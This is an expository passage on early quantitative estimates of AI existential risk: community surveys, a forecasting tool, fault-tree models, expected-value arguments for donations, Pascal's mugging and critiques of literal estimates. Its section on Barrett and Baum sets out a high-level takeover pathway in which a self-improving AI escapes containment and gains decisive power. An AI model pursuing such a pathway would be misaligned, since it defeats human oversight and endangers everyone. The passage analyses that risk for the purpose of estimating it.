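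Some of the other results suggest group influence. Technical knowledge seems to have made little difference to fear of AI. In the 2012 data, 14.4% of those who worked in computing named it, compared with 13.5% of all respondents. In 2011, committed members were more likely to believe the "many worlds" interpretation of quantum mechanics, which Yudkowsky had defended in the Sequences. But in 2012, people who could solve the Schrödinger equation, the theory's central equation, gave the interpretation an average probability of 54.3%, against 51.3% for those who could not, a difference that could easily be due to chance. If belief rises with membership but not with knowledge of physics, members were probably relying on Yudkowsky's essays.

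LessWrong members did not simply adopt all of Yudkowsky's views. He promoted cryonics, the freezing of dead people in the hope of reviving them, but committed members, who were more likely than newcomers to have signed up for it, gave it a lower chance of working.

The link between involvement and pessimism may also have been weaker than it first appeared. In 2013 the organisers found no interesting correlations with time in the community, but they used a stricter threshold and did not include reading of the Sequences in that analysis.

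### How readers reacted

Some readers were surprised that so few respondents had named AI, given LessWrong's history. After the 2011 survey, one wrote that the result did not look good for the Singularity Institute, since 38.5% of respondents had read at least three-quarters of the Sequences but only 16.5% had named AI. The reader asked whether the issue was too hard to grasp, the institute had explained it badly, or this was "the wisdom of crowds".

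Another reader replied that if the other 83.5% had named AI, people would have taken it as a sign of groupthink. The complaint is fair, because no result could have supported the institute's argument if a low share counted against it and a high share counted as groupthink.

A third reader had expected LessWrong to exaggerate the danger, since the site existed partly out of concern about AI. The survey made this reader think the exaggeration was smaller than expected. But the reader saw nothing that would bias members the other way, and so still thought it right to estimate a somewhat lower risk than the community did.

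Several people objected that the institute's supporters had no reason to be embarrassed, because Alexander had asked which disaster was most *likely*, not which was most worrying. One said a person could consistently think that unfriendly AI was half as probable as nuclear war but a thousand times as bad. The expected harm from AI would then be 500 times as great, but that person should still choose nuclear war in the poll.

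Others argued that building a friendly AI might be the best protection against other dangers. One reader imagined a world in which other disasters were certain to kill everyone in 2100 unless somebody had built a friendly AI by then. AI would not be the most likely cause of extinction in that world, but building a friendly one would be the only way to survive. Another answered that if friendly AI was 50 years away and some other dangers might strike within 10 or 20, people would have to deal with those dangers directly.

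The 2014 survey confirmed that many readers supported work on AI safety without considering AI the top risk. Respondents rated their agreement with MIRI's mission at 3.9 out of 5 on average, but fewer than one in six named unfriendly AI as the top risk.

The 2012 results led one reader to wonder whether the site was discussing the wrong dangers, since the two kinds of pandemic together had received almost a third of the votes. Another reader later argued from the same figures that AI's share, though far from a majority, was very high compared with most communities. That reader gave no data on other communities, but in 2012 it would probably have been hard to find another group of a thousand people, outside AI safety, in which one in seven thought AI was the most likely cause of such a disaster.

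## Attempts to calculate the risk from a model

Poll respondents usually give an overall impression of the danger. A few researchers instead tried to divide the problem into parts, estimate each part and combine the results. In 2009 the Singularity Institute released a web tool of this kind. In 2015 the Global Challenges Foundation published a report with a range for the risk from AI, and in 2016 two risk analysts published a diagram of how an AI catastrophe could happen. None of them calculated a probability that AI would destroy humanity.

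### The Uncertain Future

The Singularity Institute developed The Uncertain Future mainly in the summer of 2008 and released it in December 2009. In *Changing the Frame of AI Futurism*, Rayhawk, Salamon and colleagues (2009) presented it as an alternative to the single detailed story that futurists usually tell. Users answered questions about when human-level AI would arrive. For most questions, they entered a probability distribution (a curve showing how likely they thought each possible value was) instead of a single best guess.

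The first questions were about AI that copies the human brain in software. *A5 Math*, one of the tool's help pages, explains that the program multiplied three probabilities for each year up to 2070:

1. AI is possible in principle.
2. The best-funded project can afford a computer powerful enough to simulate a brain.
3. Neuroscientists know enough about the brain to copy it.

The user entered the first and third directly. The program calculated the second from her estimates of how long computer chips would keep improving at their usual rate, how much money the project would have, and how much computing power a simulated brain would need.

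She then estimated when people might build AI from a theory of intelligence, without copying the brain. To get the probability of at least one kind of AI, the program added the two probabilities and subtracted their product, so that it didn't count futures with both kinds twice. It also brought the date forward if she expected techniques such as embryo selection to produce cleverer scientists. Finally, she estimated the chance that a nuclear war or other disaster would interrupt progress.

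In an example calculation for 2050 with invented answers, a user gives 90%, 80% and 50% for the three conditions, 25% for the other kind of AI, and 20% for a disaster. She expects no help from cleverer scientists.

P(brain-like AI) = 0.9 × 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.36

P(any human-level AI) = 0.36 + 0.25 − (0.36 × 0.25) = 0.52

P(AI or disaster) = 0.52 + 0.2 − (0.52 × 0.2) ≈ 0.62

The last figure was the tool's final output, which *A10 Math* calls the probability that "business-as-usual has been disrupted". It counts the arrival of AI as a disruption whatever the AI does next, so it is not an estimate of risk, though it is easy to mistake for one. Two users who agreed about the dates would get the same graph even if one expected AI to cure every disease and the other expected it to kill everyone.

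The Uncertain Future gave no probability of an AI catastrophe. Its *Frequently Asked Questions* warned that an intelligence explosion could be catastrophic if the AI lacked carefully programmed human-friendly goals, but the questionnaire did not ask how likely that was. A user who wanted a figure had to estimate that likelihood herself and multiply it by her probability of human-level AI, adjusted for disasters that might stop the research first.

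The program's biggest simplification was to treat the user's uncertainties as independent. The tool's makers explained why this is wrong with an example. If a working copy of the brain has to include every neuron, it will need both more computing power and better brain scans, so the two requirements rise together. Three conditions that each have a 50% chance of being met have a 12.5% chance of all being met if they are independent, but a 50% chance if a single unknown fact settles all three. The makers acknowledged that very early AI and very long delays were both more likely than their graphs showed.

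Another flaw in the published formulas is that only the chance of brain-like AI depends on the user's answer about whether AI is possible. A user who was certain that AI was impossible would still get some chance of it from the other route, unless she also set the date for that route far in the future.

The tool was more useful for finding where people disagreed. Rayhawk and colleagues pointed out that two users who got different dates could compare their answers and argue about the one that caused the difference. A user who knew nothing about nuclear war could borrow an expert's estimate from a list beside the question. These lists were not always reliable. In the list for other disasters, Rees's estimate appeared as even odds of human extinction this century, although in his book he had given those odds for the survival of present civilisation.

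### Pamlin and Armstrong's range of 0% to 10%

In February 2015 the Global Challenges Foundation published *12 Risks that threaten human civilisation*, by its project manager, Dennis Pamlin, and Stuart Armstrong of the Future of Humanity Institute. Pamlin and Armstrong looked for dangers that could have an "infinite impact", meaning either the end of all human life or a collapse of civilisation into great suffering with no recovery. This is close to Bostrom's definition of an existential catastrophe, though a stable civilisation that wasted most of its potential would not clearly count as an infinite impact.

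*12 Risks That Threaten Human Civilisation* put the chance of an "infinite impact" from AI within a hundred years at between 0% and 10%. Over the same period, it gave 0.1% for unknown consequences, 0.01% each for synthetic biology and nanotechnology, and 0.005% for nuclear war. It gave 0.01% for extreme climate change, but over two hundred years.

The gap between the risk estimates for AI and nuclear war is mostly due to severity. Pamlin and Armstrong cited estimates of around 10% for a nuclear conflict in the next century or so. Together with their 0.005% figure for nuclear war, this implies that only about one such conflict in 2,000 would cause human extinction or permanently end civilisation. They thought extremely intelligent AI was unique because it was more likely to cause extinction than a lesser disaster. The medians from the 2008 Oxford conference had suggested something similar.

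It is much less clear how Pamlin and Armstrong arrived at the range for AI. To choose the twelve risks, they searched the academic literature for dangers that might have an infinite impact, compared their list with the priorities of leading organisations, and held workshops in Oxford and London in January 2014. The workshops' main result was an extra risk, "global system collapse". Beard and colleagues complained that the report had no transparent method for establishing its probabilities. Pamlin and Armstrong called the probabilities "placeholder estimates", which they hoped to improve with expert questioning, simulations and other methods.

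Rowe and Beard (2018), in *Probabilities, methodologies and the evidence base in existential risk assessments*, noted that a placeholder estimate can be useful because it lets people get on with other work, and that it need not be as accurate as one used to divide up a budget. They also warned that the media and policymakers tend to reduce a range to a single number by taking the middle or one of the ends. Anyone who did this with Pamlin and Armstrong's range could report the risk from AI as zero, 5% or 10%.

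Taken literally, the range allows AI to be either the greatest or the least of the twelve dangers. But almost anyone who takes the upper end seriously would rank AI near the top. For example, a reader who is 99% sure that the true figure is zero, and gives a 1% chance that it is 10%, has an overall estimate of 0.01 × 0.1, or 0.1%. That equals the report's figure for unknown consequences and is twenty times its figure for nuclear war. The ranking depends on how much weight the top of the range deserves, which the report did not settle.

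### Barrett and Baum's fault tree

Pamlin and Armstrong had named fault trees as one way to improve their figures. Safety engineers use these diagrams to work out how a system such as a nuclear reactor might fail. The disaster goes at the top and its possible causes branch below it. An AND gate means every cause beneath it must occur, and an OR gate means any one is enough. If the causes are independent, an analyst multiplies their probabilities at an AND gate, and at an OR gate multiplies the probabilities that each cause does not occur and subtracts the product from one.

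Barrett and Baum (2016), in *A Model of Pathways to Artificial Superintelligence Catastrophe*, drew such a tree from the existing literature, especially Bostrom's *Superintelligence*. They considered only one type of disaster, in which an AI repeatedly improves itself, becomes superintelligent, gains enough power to dominate the world, and uses that power to cause a global catastrophe. Six conditions must all hold:

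- It is possible for AI to become superintelligent in this way.
- People build a "seed AI", the system that begins the process.
- Containment fails, so the AI gains its overwhelming advantage.
- People's attempts to give it safe goals fail.
- The AI does not make its own goals safe.
- Nothing deters it from acting unsafely.

The list clarifies some earlier disagreements, because three of the researchers Kruel interviewed each denied a different condition. Littman doubted that a machine could improve itself very far by introspection, Uther relied on an off switch, and Loosemore thought safe motives were easy to design. Since all six conditions are necessary, this kind of catastrophe would not happen if any one of these objections were correct.

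The lower levels of the tree contain many alternatives. People might create a seed AI by copying a whole brain, by designing a general intelligence, or by building a program that is poor at most things but excellent at AI research. Its goals might be unsafe because nobody tried to make them safe, because the theory was wrong, because of a coding or hardware fault, because an adversary interfered, or for some other reason. Barrett and Baum added "other" branches in several places to allow for causes nobody had thought of.

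They did not put a probability on any branch, explaining that many of the quantities were highly uncertain and that estimating them rigorously would have taken far more research. Nobody had records of self-improving AIs escaping containment, like the records engineers use to estimate how often a valve sticks. Fault trees can give very wide ranges even for dangers with a long history. Rowe and Beard cite an earlier fault tree, by Barrett and two colleagues, for accidental nuclear war between the United States and Russia. It gave a 90% confidence range of 0.001% to 7% a year.

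Even a complete set of numbers would not have given the total risk from AI. The tree leaves out wars fought with less capable machines and the war over artilects that de Garis predicted. Barrett and Baum also assumed, for the sake of analysis, that losing control to a superintelligence is not a catastrophe in itself. Someone who disagrees would need to put a different event at the top of the tree.

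### How the structure drives the answer

The shape of a model can matter as much as the numbers in it. Barrett and Baum described their disaster as a sequence of five steps: people create a seed AI, it improves itself, it becomes superintelligent, it gains a decisive advantage, and it causes a catastrophe. If each step has a 50% chance once the earlier ones have happened, then:

P(all five steps) = 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.5 ≈ 0.03

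Now take their five ways in which an attempt at safe goals might fail. If they are independent and each has a 10% chance, the chance of at least one failure is:

P(at least one failure) = 1 − (0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9) ≈ 0.41

The individual probabilities in the second calculation are a fifth of those in the first, but the result is about 13 times as high. This is because the first calculation is *conjunctive*, meaning that everything on the list must happen, while the second is *disjunctive*, meaning that any one thing is enough.

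Much of the argument about AI risk is about whether catastrophe or safety depends on a long series of conditions. Sceptics think many things must happen before a catastrophe, and that each added condition makes it less likely. Pessimists apply the same reasoning to safety, which they think requires the theory, the code and the protection against sabotage all to be right. Barrett and Baum's tree contains both structures, so drawing it does not settle the disagreement.

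They labelled the gates for some possible safety measures "AND/OR?", because nobody knew whether one successful measure would be enough or whether several had to work together. Their text on containment is inconsistent. In one sentence, containment fails if the limits on self-improvement fail *or* if the measures to hold a finished superintelligence fail. In the next, the AI gains its advantage if it becomes superintelligent *and* nobody contains it. If each safeguard has an independent 50% chance of failing, the first version gives a 75% chance of disaster and the second gives 25%. The second makes more sense, because a superintelligence that is still contained has not taken over.

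Long chains are a useful check on the *conjunction fallacy*, the mistake of judging a combination of events to be more likely than one of those events alone. For example, the story that an AI will kill everyone by escaping from a bank, copying itself across the internet and releasing an engineered virus cannot be more likely than AI killing everyone in some way, but people might find the detailed story easier to believe. Rayhawk and colleagues worried that even experts put too much confidence in scenarios they could easily picture. They found that many users of their tool gave the course of events they expected less than half of the total probability.

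The opposite mistake is to calculate the probability of one route and treat it as the whole risk. Suppose there are five independent routes to catastrophe, each with the five steps described above. Each route has a probability of about 3%, but the chance that at least one leads to catastrophe is about 15%. An analyst who thought of only one route would report about a fifth of the true figure. Demski multiplied his five factors and then rounded the product up to allow for other scenarios. A fault tree can include an "other" branch for the same purpose, but the analyst then has to guess the probability of something nobody has described.

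Dividing a problem into more alternative ways an outcome could happen tends to raise the estimate, through the unpacking bias that Sandberg and Bostrom mentioned, while dividing it into more required steps tends to lower it. People who are reluctant to assign 99% to any step will get a low answer if there are enough steps. For example, twenty steps at 90% each give a combined probability of 12%.

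The total also depends on how the parts are related. An AI that has escaped its makers and outwitted everyone who tried to stop it is probably capable of the next step too. If each of the five steps has an 80% chance given the ones before, the total is 33% rather than 3%. In the disjunctive case, the five failures might tend to happen in the same careless project. If they always occurred together, the 41% would fall to 10%.

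### How good the methods were

Beard and colleagues reviewed 67 published claims about the likelihood of existential hazards. They rated the methods behind the claims on rigour (how well the method used the available evidence), handling of uncertainty, ease of use, and how useful the results were for policy and communication. They described the ratings as informal. The table shows where the early figures fit.

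| Method | Early examples | Rigour | Handling of uncertainty | Usefulness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Analytical argument | Gott's doomsday calculation | Very low | Very low | Very low |
| Individual opinion | Bostrom in 2002, Rees, the *Stern Review*, Kruel's interviews | Low to medium | Very low | Low |
| Survey average | The 2008 Oxford survey, Müller and Bostrom, the LessWrong polls | Medium | Low | Low |
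| Structured questioning of experts | Pamlin and Armstrong | Medium to high | Medium | Medium |
| Fault tree | Barrett and Baum | Medium | Low | Medium |
| Bayesian network | The Uncertain Future | Medium to high | High | Medium |

Some examples belong in two rows. Leslie combined his own opinion with the doomsday argument. Beard and colleagues thought Bostrom had probably done something similar in 2002, when he set out direct and indirect methods but showed no calculation. They rated individual opinion highly for ease of use, which probably explains why it was so common.

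The ratings are for each method at its best, and some early examples fell well short of that. Pamlin and Armstrong belong in the fourth row because they consulted experts in an organised way, but they did not ask for several rounds of estimates or explain how they reached their probabilities. A Bayesian network is a diagram of how events influence one another. Beard and colleagues rated it above a fault tree mainly because it can represent causes that depend on each other. The Uncertain Future treated most of its parts as independent, so it lost much of that advantage.

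A good method doesn't guarantee a good estimate. Beard and colleagues describe two analyses of the chance that laboratory research on influenza would start a pandemic. Both used the same simple model. They multiplied the chance that a worker would catch the virus by the chance that it would then escape the laboratory's controls, but their results differed by a factor of more than ten million, even though laboratory infections are real events that people can count.

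There was nothing comparable to count for AI. Beard and colleagues found that every source on the threat from AI relied at least partly on opinion. They suggested the Delphi technique as an improvement, for AI and for any update of Pamlin and Armstrong's report. In a Delphi study, experts give estimates and reasons anonymously, read a summary of everyone's answers, and then revise their own. Such a study would have recorded the reasoning that most early surveys left out, although the technique can also push experts towards a consensus that the evidence does not support.

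Later researchers have described in more detail how AI might cause a catastrophe, but they still struggle to turn these descriptions into usable numbers. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (2026) reports that such analyses are difficult to use directly for setting risk thresholds or choosing between policies.

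## Expected-value calculations built on the probabilities

A probability of catastrophe does not tell a donor whether to pay for AI research or malaria nets. She also needs to know how much a catastrophe would destroy and how far her money would lower the chance of one. Expected value combines the two:

expected benefit = reduction in the probability of catastrophe × value lost in a catastrophe

Between 2003 and 2013, several people put numbers into this formula. Bostrom valued humanity's future so highly that even a tiny reduction in risk seemed better than any ordinary charity. Anna Salamon of the Singularity Institute counted only people who were already alive and relied on high probabilities instead.

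### Astronomical waste

Bostrom (2003), in *Astronomical Waste*, started from the cost of delay. An advanced civilisation could use the energy of the stars to support an enormous number of happy people, so every year before humanity settles space is a year of lives that nobody gets to live. He estimated the loss for the Virgo Supercluster, the group of galaxies that includes our own, from three rough inputs:

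- It contains about 10¹³ stars.
- A computer built around one star could perform about 10⁴² operations a second.
- Simulating a human brain takes about 10¹⁷ operations a second.

10¹³ × 10⁴² / 10¹⁷ = 10³⁸

The supercluster could therefore support 10³⁸ simulated people at a time. If each lives for about a century, a century's delay means 10³⁸ fewer lives, or about 10²⁹ for each second of delay. For readers who doubted that a simulation could be a person, he repeated the calculation with ten billion biological humans around each star. The loss was still more than ten trillion potential lives a second.

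Bostrom concluded that utilitarians, who want to maximise total well-being, should put reducing existential risk before everything else, including developing technology quickly. Galaxies last for billions of years, so a delay wastes a tiny fraction of their resources, whereas extinction wastes all of them. If the resources last a billion years, cutting the risk by one percentage point is worth a delay of ten million years, or 1% of that time. On this reasoning, Yudkowsky's early slogan about getting to the singularity as fast as possible was a mistake unless speed itself made humanity safer. Later writers often use Bostrom's phrase for the loss from extinction, as *Astronomical waste* points out, although he coined it for the loss from delay.

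The conclusion depends on counting people who may never exist. Bostrom also considered the view that people have duties only to those who are alive or will in fact be born. On that view, sudden extinction would cut about 40 years from each of six billion lives, which he considered a very large disaster but similar in scale to poverty and disease. Extinction would be far worse if some people already alive might live long enough to benefit from the settlement of space, and he thought it unreasonable to put the chance of that below 1%. But those people would also have a reason to settle space sooner, because anyone who died of old age first would not benefit.

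### Bostrom's calculation of 2013

In the 2013 paper that contains his "10–20 per cent" remark, Bostrom estimated the value of small reductions in risk. He began with the philosopher Derek Parfit's comparison of peace, a nuclear war that kills 99% of people, and one that kills everyone. Unlike most people, Parfit thought the difference between the two wars was greater than the difference between peace and the first war, because only the second war would prevent all future generations from existing.

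Bostrom's cautious version ignores space travel and simulated minds. The Earth should stay habitable for another billion years, and at least a billion people could live on it at a time. With lives of about a hundred years, the number of future lives is:

10⁹ × 10⁹ / 100 = 10¹⁶

He then supposed that somebody reduces existential risk by a millionth of one percentage point, or 10⁻⁸:

10¹⁶ × 10⁻⁸ = 10⁸

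The expected benefit is 100 million lives.

His larger version covers minds that run on computers throughout the accessible universe, and gives 10⁵² lives of ordinary length. To allow for doubt, he gave this estimate only a 1% chance of being correct, which leaves 10⁵⁰. He also shrank the reduction in risk to a billionth of a billionth of one percentage point, or 10⁻²⁰:

10⁵² × 0.01 × 10⁻²⁰ = 10³⁰

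Bostrom described the result as a hundred billion times the value of a billion lives, or 10²⁰ lives. A reader who tried to repeat the sum, in *Help me understand this expected value calculation*, found that Bostrom had understated it by a factor of ten billion. The error doesn't change the conclusion, because either number far exceeds the value of any ordinary charity. The 1% discount for doubt also makes little difference, because the larger estimate would add less than the cautious one only if its chance of being right were below one in 10³⁶.

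Bostrom derived from this a rule he called "maxipok", which is to maximise the probability of an "OK outcome", meaning any outcome without an existential catastrophe. He offered it as a rule of thumb for people acting out of general concern for humanity, and accepted that there are other moral aims.

One of the works he cited, Jason Matheny's 2007 paper on reducing the risk of human extinction, made a similar argument by calculating the cost of each life-year saved. Matheny imagined a $20 billion defence system that halves a one-in-a-million chance that an asteroid will wipe out humanity this century. If humanity would otherwise survive for another 1.6 million years with a population of ten billion, the system saves an expected eight billion life-years at $2.50 each. If humanity would die out within a thousand years anyway, each life-year costs $4,000. Matheny could use records of past impacts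 to estimate the asteroid risk, but a similar calculation for AI safety required guessing both the risk and how research would affect it.

### Salamon's lives per dollar

Salamon made those guesses in the closing talk of the 2009 Singularity Summit. She wanted people to write down rough estimates before making large decisions, and used AI as her example. One listener recorded her inputs in *Back of the envelope calculations around the singularity*:

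| Input | Salamon's estimate |
|---|---|
| Somebody eventually builds AI, if nothing else destroys humanity first | 80% |
| AI without safeguards kills everyone | 80% |
| People manage to build safeguards | 40% |
| Current work makes the difference | 30% |

0.8 × 0.8 × 0.4 × 0.3 ≈ 0.077

Salamon rounded this to 7% and multiplied it by the seven billion people then alive to get 490 million expected lives. She put the return on funding at about 800 lives per $100, which implies a total cost of about $61 million for the work.

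The 7% was the chance that current work would save the world. The New Atlantis (2009), blogging from the summit, mistakenly reported it as the risk from AI and guessed that it meant a 7% chance of the world ending. Salamon's first two inputs imply a 64% risk without safeguards, nearly thirteen times the median in the Oxford survey of the year before.

A tenfold change in the probability of catastrophe changes the expected value tenfold, because the formula is a product of its inputs. The table shows the effect of lowering only the second input.

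| Chance that AI without safeguards kills everyone | Expected lives saved | Lives per dollar | Cost per life |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 490 million | 8 | $0.125 |
| 8% | 49 million | 0.8 | $1.25 |
| 0.8% | 4.9 million | 0.08 | $12.50 |
| 0.08% | 490,000 | 0.008 | $125 |

At the time, donors who wanted good evidence looked for charities that could save a life for under $1,000. Salamon's estimate could be too optimistic by a factor of 8,000 and still match them. Nilsson had told Kruel that the risk of extinction this century was 0.01%. If that figure replaces Salamon's 64%, saving a life costs about $800. So people who disagreed greatly about the danger could still have agreed about the donation if they accepted her other inputs.

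The best argument for using rough numbers is that a conclusion can hold even if the numbers are far off. Scott Alexander later made this argument on his blog Slate Star Codex, in response to the journalist Dylan Matthews, who doubted that charities working on existential risk could be so effective. Alexander gave the example of an estimate of how much good a doctor does. It might be wrong by a factor of ten or even fifty, but no believable figure would change the conclusion drawn from it. The AI calculation is less reliable than that estimate, because researchers can count doctors and patients, while Salamon multiplied four guesses. If each guess was ten times too high, the result was 10,000 times too high, and saving a life would cost $1,250.

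Her last input was the most doubtful. A 30% chance that current work would make the difference was very high for a handful of researchers who did not know what design they were trying to make safe. The formula also omits the possibility that the work does harm. The listener who recorded the inputs thought AI was more likely to be "messy", and to develop by experiment, than to follow from a clean mathematical theory. If so, money for the Singularity Institute, which favoured the clean approach, might make things slightly worse by discouraging work on the messy kind. If the work has a 7% chance of preventing a catastrophe and a 6% chance of causing one, the net benefit falls to one percentage point, or about 1.1 lives per dollar. If the second figure is 8%, donations cause more expected deaths than they prevent.

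One reader of the listener's post described a statement such as "Probability that AI will kill us = 80%" as "entirely devoid of content". Another replied that the poster had taken the number from Salamon rather than inventing it.

Salamon warned her audience not to trust the calculation too much and to redo it carefully if the stakes looked high, but she also said that she had discussed it with many people and that "the bargain seems robust". In 2013 Kruel publicised the figure as the number of lives saved per dollar given to MIRI. A defender objected that the talk had been about the value of a good outcome from AI, not about donations to one institute. The objection was weak, because Salamon had given the same figure for the institute, as a very crude estimate, when a forum reader asked where to send $1,000. Muehlhauser, by then MIRI's director, thought the estimate was nowhere near robust.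 Salamon agreed, saying that the issue now seemed more complicated and that she put the effect of a donation lower than in 2009, though still high.

*Safety Culture and the Marginal Effect of a Dollar* reached a similar figure by another route. Its author put the risk from AI at 10% and supposed that a hundred good papers, at $100,000 each, would convince the 30% of researchers who ignored safety but were open to persuasion:

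0.1 × 0.3 / (100 × 100,000) = 3 × 10⁻⁹

Multiplying this by seven billion people gives 21 lives per dollar. The author wrote "a little over two", a tenfold error like the one in Demski's first calculation. Even two lives per dollar was so high that the author was suspicious of the model.

### Pascal's mugging

Multiplying small probabilities by huge values can lead to absurd decisions. Yudkowsky named this problem "Pascal's mugging" in 2007, after Blaise Pascal, who argued for believing in God because the possible reward was infinite. In his example, a stranger asks you for five dollars and threatens, if you refuse, to use magic powers to kill a number of people too large to write out. Suppose you put the chance that he is telling the truth at one in 10²⁴, and he threatens 10³⁰ people. Refusing would then lead to a million expected deaths. If you become more sceptical, he can name a larger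 number. In Bostrom's 2009 version, a mugger who has forgotten his weapon persuades Pascal to hand over his wallet by promising an enormous reward the next day.

Some donors reasoned this way about extinction. GiveWell's *Why we can't take expected value estimates literally (even when they're unbiased)* (2011) mentions numerous people who thought that charities working to prevent sudden extinction must be the best, because saving humanity was worth so much that "any imaginable probability of success" would be enough.

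People who worked on AI replied that their case was different because the probability was not tiny. In 2013 Yudkowsky rejected every argument for work on existential risk that multiplied a tiny probability by a vast payoff. He argued that if one danger had only a tiny chance of deciding the world's fate, another should have a larger chance, and people should worry about that one instead. Acting on a 5% chance that AI will kill everyone is not a case of Pascal's mugging, just as insuring a house against fire is not.

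The reply answers only part of the objection. A donor needs the probability that her money changes the outcome, which is far smaller than the risk itself. On Salamon's figures, $1,000 lowers the risk by about one in a million. A voter also has a tiny chance of changing the outcome, and most people don't think voting is a mugging, because a million votes together plainly matter. But it was in doubt whether a million donations to AI safety would matter. The reply also doesn't protect Bostrom's larger calculation. A reduction in risk of 10⁻²⁰ is well below anything a person could estimate, and it seems worth paying for only because the number of future lives is so large.

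### Karnofsky's case against literal estimates

Holden Karnofsky, co-founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell, wrote in GiveWell's *Singularity Summit* (2010) that people had asked him several times about the value of a donation to the Singularity Institute. His 2011 essay was a general answer to expected-value calculations of this kind, and he published a critique of the institute itself a year later.

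He objected that donors who simply pick the highest estimate give a wild guess the same weight as a careful measurement. If you could save a drowning child by ruining a $1,000 suit, but guessed that the same $1,000 would save two lives if spent on medical research, you would let the child drown by following this rule. Charities would also have no reason to be open about their results, because a donor who looks closely may only find that they achieve less than the theory predicts.

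Karnofsky's remedy was to combine each estimate with a *prior*, meaning what you would have expected before seeing the estimate. He used online reviews to show why. A restaurant with 200 reviews that average 4.75 stars is a safer choice than one with three reviews that average 5. The website BeerAdvocate dealt with this problem by adding ten imaginary reviews at the site's average of 3.66 to every beer's score. With the same adjustment, the restaurants score:

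(200 × 4.75 + 10 × 3.66) / 210 ≈ 4.70

(3 × 5 + 10 × 3.66) / 13 ≈ 3.97

For charities he replaced the reviews with two normal distributions, or bell curves. One describes how much good such actions usually do, and the other describes the likely error in the estimate. The wider a curve, the less it should count. If the prior has mean *m* and standard deviation *s*, and the estimate is *E* with an error of standard deviation *e*, then:

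adjusted value = (m/s² + E/e²) / (1/s² + 1/e²)

Suppose that the values of actions average 0, with a standard deviation of 1, and somebody estimates that a donation is worth 10. The donation's expected value depends on how reliable that estimate is.

| Standard deviation of the error | Adjusted value |
|---|---|
| 0.5 | 8 |
| 1 | 5 |
| 3 | 1 |
| 10 | 0.1 |

A precise estimate survives almost intact, and a very rough one barely moves the prior.

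Karnofsky applied this to Pascal's mugging by supposing that an estimate of *X* is so rough that its error also has a standard deviation of *X*. The formula then becomes *X*/(*X*² + 1). After the adjustment, a claim of 1 is worth 0.5, a claim of 10 about 0.1, and a claim of 100 about 0.01. The credibility of the mugger's claim therefore falls faster than the stakes rise. He pointed out that cutting an estimate by 99.99% sounds cautious, but a large enough claim would still determine the decision. This adjustment prevents that.

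Rough estimates cause problems even if they are as likely to be too low as too high, as Muehlhauser's *The Optimizer's Curse and How to Beat It* explains. If a donor has unbiased estimates of the value of ten charities that all do no good, some estimates will be too high by chance. If she picks the charity with the highest estimate, she will expect about 1.5 standard deviations more than she gets. Calculations about AI were especially exposed to this problem because they had very large errors and attracted attention by producing the highest numbers.

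### The choice of prior

The philosopher Toby Ord, a founder of the charity adviser Giving What We Can, replied in a comment on the essay that he agreed with adjusting estimates towards a prior. Someone who scores 150 on one IQ test, for example, should be expected to score lower on the next. But he thought a bell curve was the wrong prior for cases such as Pascal's mugging. Even in ordinary health work, some programmes do harm, and others save so much money that their cost per life saved is close to zero.

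The shape of the prior matters because a bell curve has very thin tails. With a standard deviation of 1, it puts the chance that an action is worth more than 10 at about one in 10²³. Someone who starts with that prior has nearly ruled out exceptional opportunities before looking at the evidence. Under a curve with thicker tails, very good opportunities are rare but possible, so the prior reduces a high estimate by less. Karnofsky answered that bell curves, on an ordinary or a logarithmic scale, were more reasonable for existential risk than Ord thought, and that most of his own argument did not depend on them.

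The logarithmic version gives a different result for AI. Suppose that a typical good charity saves a life for $1,000, that most charities are within a factor of ten of this, and that Salamon's estimate of 12.5 cents a life could easily be wrong by a factor of a thousand. In powers of ten, the standard deviation is 1 for the prior and 3 for the error, so Salamon's estimate gets a tenth of the weight. The median for AI research is then about $400 a life, and a charity with solid evidence at $300 would look better. If charities vary as widely as the error, Salamon's estimate gets half the weight, and the median falls to about $11, which beats almost every alternative.

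Nobody could say which prior was right. David Barry, who also commented on the essay, found the same difficulty with charities that treat parasitic worms. He assumed that the published cost of $100 a life was among the best 5%, and calculated that a donor should expect to pay about $260 a life if most such charities fell within a tenfold range, or about $4,500 if they covered a ten-thousandfold range. Karnofsky conceded that it was unclear whether to compare a charity with others of its type, with all charities or with all good deeds, and wrote that he trusted his intuitions more than his formal framework. Coverage Critic's *The Optimizer's Curse & Wrong-Way Reductions* (2019) criticised his and Muehlhauser's solution as a "wrong-way reduction", which replaces a hard problem with a harder one. This is fair if anyone expects the formula to produce a number, but Karnofsky mainly wanted to use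 it to explain why donors should prefer good evidence.

Another commenter, Jonah S., thought intuition would do worse than explicit calculation, because the best projects may do thousands of times more good than average ones and people's feelings register such differences poorly. He expected calculation to be most useful for comparing work on global catastrophes with foreign aid.

Dario Amodei, who had worked out the mathematics for the essay, disagreed. He thought expected value was a sound goal but a poor working method, like trying to explain the Second World War by simulating every particle on Earth. He considered the extreme technologies people worried about poorly understood and mostly far off, and the existential risks he took seriously were mainly asteroids and nuclear war. Amodei later co-founded the AI company Anthropic. According to Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment*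 (2026), he said in 2025 that there was a 25% chance of things going "really, really badly" with AI. His change of mind is compatible with the 2011 essay, since better evidence should move people more than rough guesses do. But if people need many years to prepare for the danger, waiting for that evidence leaves them less time.

### The size of the future and the risks that come later

Karnofsky also resisted the sharp distinction that Parfit and Bostrom drew between extinction and lesser disasters. In a 2014 conversation with Luke Muehlhauser and Eliezer Yudkowsky about existential risk, he said the right focus was global catastrophic risks, not existential risks. A donor who takes this view doesn't need to estimate how many people might live in the next billion years.

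In *Mistakes in the moral mathematics of existential risk*, the philosopher David Thorstad argues that such estimates exaggerate the value of reducing the risk, even for people who care about the distant future. One of his criticisms is that they ignore *background risk*, the danger from everything else in this century and all later ones. Bostrom's figure of 10¹⁶ lives requires humanity to survive for ten million centuries, and preventing a catastrophe in this century does not remove the risks in later ones.

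Suppose that the risk of extinction is 20% in every century. If humanity avoids extinction in this century, it can expect 1/0.2, or five, centuries in all, including this one. With a billion lives in each century, reducing this century's risk by Bostrom's 10⁻⁸ is worth:

10⁻⁸ × 5 × 10⁹ = 50

The benefit falls from 100 million lives to 50 lives. At a constant risk of 1% a century, it is 1,000 lives. Pessimism about the risk therefore weakens this argument for reducing it, as long as the pessimist expects the danger to last. Most of Bostrom's result holds only if the risk in later centuries averages less than about one in ten million per century.

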